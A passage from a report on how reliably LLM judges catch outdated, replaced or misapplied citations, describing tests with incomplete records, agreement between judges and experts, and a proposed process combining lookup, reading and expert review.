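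The third answer showed that one judge in the pilot was weak. Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight model, caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations, but it also called the old document outdated in 43 of the 48 cases where the question was dated before the replacement. Adding two worked examples to the prompt cut those false alarms to five.

A judge gets credit for catching an outdated citation only if it names the cited document and objects that it has been replaced. Without this rule, a judge could score well by objecting to something else. The rule also avoids overcounting false alarms. In the main test, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to 22 of the 48 answers that cited the replacement, but never because of the document's date or status. Shah and colleagues suspect it objected because the question used the old document's title.

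### What happened when the record had gaps

Each of four judges received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, without any sentence that mentioned the replacement. When the judges also received the correct entry from the record, each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A program that looks up the document in the same record would catch all 48, so this result is weak evidence of the judges' ability.

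The team then deleted a random half of the replacements from the record. For those 24, the entry now listed the replaced document as "in force", although the judge still had both texts. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each judge caught and, after the slash, how many of the 48 documents that were only updated it wrongly called outdated.

| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | "In force", as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning of gaps |
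|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 / 6 | 1 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 18 / 4 | 22 / 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 / 8 | 9 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 24 / 10 | 23 / 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 / 9 | 9 / 4 | 11 / 5 | 17 / 9 | 17 / 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 5 / 1 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. When they missed an outdated citation, they nearly always passed the answer without comment. Gemini caught the outdated citation to RFC 1142 from the texts alone but missed it once the record listed RFC 1142 as in force, even though the replacement is titled "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic".

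The wording "no replacement recorded" is accurate even when the record has a gap, but it helped little. Warning the judges that the record omitted some replacements helped three of them much more, though it also brought back most of their false alarms. This suggests that they went back to relying on the texts rather than weighing the texts against the record. The gains are statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5 but not for Claude, which had lost only eight catches. Gemma recovered only five of the 13 catches it had lost.

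Shah and colleagues repeated the main comparison with a second random set of 24 deleted entries, half of which were also in the first set. The record again reduced the number that every judge caught, from 22 to 4 for Gemini and from 19 to 12 for Claude.

The judges' behaviour is partly reasonable, since nothing in the basic prompt suggested that the record might be incomplete. The reply format may also have hidden some doubts. When the team let the judges report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 outdated citations and almost never for valid answers. The other three judges reported a conflict for at most three of the 24. A reported conflict does not count as a catch in this test, but in practice it could send the citation to an expert.

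### How far the result reaches

In this test, the judges always received the successor's text. A real system may not have that text if its record lacks the entry pointing to it. In practice, the 23 catches from texts alone would therefore depend on a search first finding the right newer document.

Replacements are also easy to recognize among RFCs. In 33 of the 48 pairs, the old and new titles were nearly identical. In the other 15, GPT-5.5 caught 13 outdated citations from the texts alone, Gemini 11, Claude seven and Gemma two. Every updated document that a judge wrongly flagged when given only the texts had nearly the same title as its update. The judges seem to have treated similarity as a sign of replacement, which often works for RFCs but would work poorly for many laws. The Act that changed section 574b does not resemble the Civil Code, and the change is one line in a long list of unrelated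 amendments.

The test covers only the replacement of whole documents in one collection. It leaves out partial amendments, chains of several replacements, and errors of place or standing. The deletions were random, whereas real gaps may be concentrated among recent changes. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since. The result is still a strong reason for developers to test their own judge by deleting entries from their record and comparing what the judge catches with and without that record.

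### Do judges agree with experts about applicability?

Several studies report high agreement between automated judges and experts, but few of them measured agreement on scope. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For LegalCiteTrust, Li and colleagues compared their judge's applicability labels with those of a legal expert. Kappa was 0.80 for statutes and 0.92 for cases. Two experts reached 0.83 with each other on the same statute citations, so the judge did about as well as can be expected. But LegalCiteTrust's applicability label mostly measures support, not scope. The expert had also led the work on the labelling rules, so the agreement partly shows how well the judge followed that expert's instructions.

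The judge in the German benchmark did grade whether answers used the right version of the law, and Prior and colleagues report a kappa of 0.75 across its four criteria. But that judge had a reference answer based on the right version, which a judge checking new answers would not have.

In broader checks, agreement between LLM judges and experts varies with the task and the experts. Across 13 medical studies, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that judges agreed with experts in 66% to 96% of cases, with a median of 83%. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found that an LLM judge and blind scoring by experts both ranked models in much the same order as the benchmark's own score for free-text answers. But a judge that ranks models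 well can still misgrade many individual citations.

The closest evidence on standing comes from a test of claims that overstate their source. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paired 198 claims, each supported by a cited passage, with slightly stronger versions that the passage does not support. One passage describes a trial in children with prolonged seizures, and the stronger claim extends the result to patients of any age. Four judges scored both claims in each pair. When asked only whether the passage supports the claim, they failed to score the supported version higher in 47% of cases. The failure rate fell to 25% when the prompt also asked about the strength of the claim. Ties count as failures, and a judge with only a few labels to choose from will often give both claims the same one. The test covers only part of standing because it leaves out the source's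 authority and age.

A judge can also accept a page as support just because it covers the right topic. *Is this Citation on Point?* tested models on real citations to American court decisions, with the page numbers changed so that the cited page no longer supported the claim. In court opinions, the models caught between 37% and 61% of these errors. In one case, GPT-5 accepted a page from a dissent as support for a rule that the dissent did not contain. In about two thirds of its misses, GPT-5 pointed to supporting words that were not on the page.

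With a stricter prompt, GPT-5 caught 69% of invalid citations, up from 56%, but it also wrongly flagged 17% of valid ones, up from 12%. Like the warning about gaps, any such instruction needs testing on valid citations too.

### Combining lookup, reading and expert review

These results suggest keeping the record away from the judge. A program and a judge can check each citation separately, and an expert can look at the cases where they disagree:

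1. **Lookup.** A program takes the as-of date and place from the question. It then checks whether the cited source exists, where it applies, whether it was in force on that date, and whether a journal has retracted it.
2. **Reading.** A search collects newer documents on the same subject and any related provisions. Without seeing the lookup result, the judge decides whether one of them replaced the source by the as-of date. It also checks whether the source's own limits fit the claim. It must quote the passage behind each objection, and a program confirms that the quotation is real.
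3. **Expert review.** An expert decides the cases in which the lookup and the reading disagree, along with any that turn on unsettled law.

Shah and colleagues did not test this procedure, but we can use their counts to estimate how well it would work with the incomplete record. The lookup would catch the 24 outdated citations whose entries remained, and the reading would add those that each judge caught from the texts alone. The table compares this total with the number each judge caught when given the incomplete record directly.

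| Judge | Given the record | Given the record and a warning | Separate lookup and reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 of 48 | 46 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 of 48 | 47 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33 of 48 | 41 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23 of 48 | 29 of 48 | 37 of 48 |

A warning works about as well for the three stronger judges. But separate checks don't depend on how a model responds to a warning, and the expert can tell from a disagreement which entry to examine. However, the reading raised between six and 12 false alarms on the 144 valid answers in the test.

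An invented example shows how much work this would leave for the expert. Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 citations, of which 100 are to replaced documents and 200 are to documents that newer ones only updated. The record is missing 10 of the 100 replacements. At Gemini's rates, the reading would find about nine of those 10. It would also raise about 25 false alarms on the updated documents and miss about nine replacements that the lookup had caught. The expert would review these roughly 43 disagreements in less than four hours, at five minutes each, compared with more than 80 hours for all 1,000 citations.

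The next table shows which step should catch each error and what could still hide it.

| Error | Step that should catch it | What could still hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Repealed or replaced source, listed in the record | Lookup | A wrong date in the record |
| Replaced source, missing from the record | Reading | The search doesn't find the successor, or the two documents look too different |
| Current rule applied to older facts | Lookup | The program takes the as-of date from the wrong event |
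| Rule from another country | Lookup | The question names no place |
| Retracted paper | Lookup | The database lacks the retraction |
| Early finding presented as settled | Reading | The judge checks only the topic |
| General rule cited where an exception applies | Reading | The search doesn't find the exception |
| Dispute over which version governs | Expert review | The judge doesn't notice that the law is unsettled |

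A program can compare dates, but an expert may have to choose the as-of date. For example, if a contract was signed under one law and broken under another, the as-of date could be the date of the signing or of the breach.

Experts will not always agree. Two annotators who reviewed the same 20 applications under the Indian solar rules agreed on whether to approve the application in 80% of cases, but on the exact set of deciding clauses in only 15%. Part of that gap arose because they wrote clause numbers differently, and neither was a legal professional. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* recommends labelling in stages, beginning with the context and the claims. Labelling this way shows whether two experts disagree about the law itself or about an earlier step, such as which date counts.

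Experts should also review a random sample of the citations that passed both the lookup and the reading, to estimate how many errors both checks miss. If an expert checks 300 of these citations and finds no errors, the error rate among all the citations that passed both checks is probably below 1%. Any error the expert finds may reveal a gap in the record, which the developer can fill before the next test.
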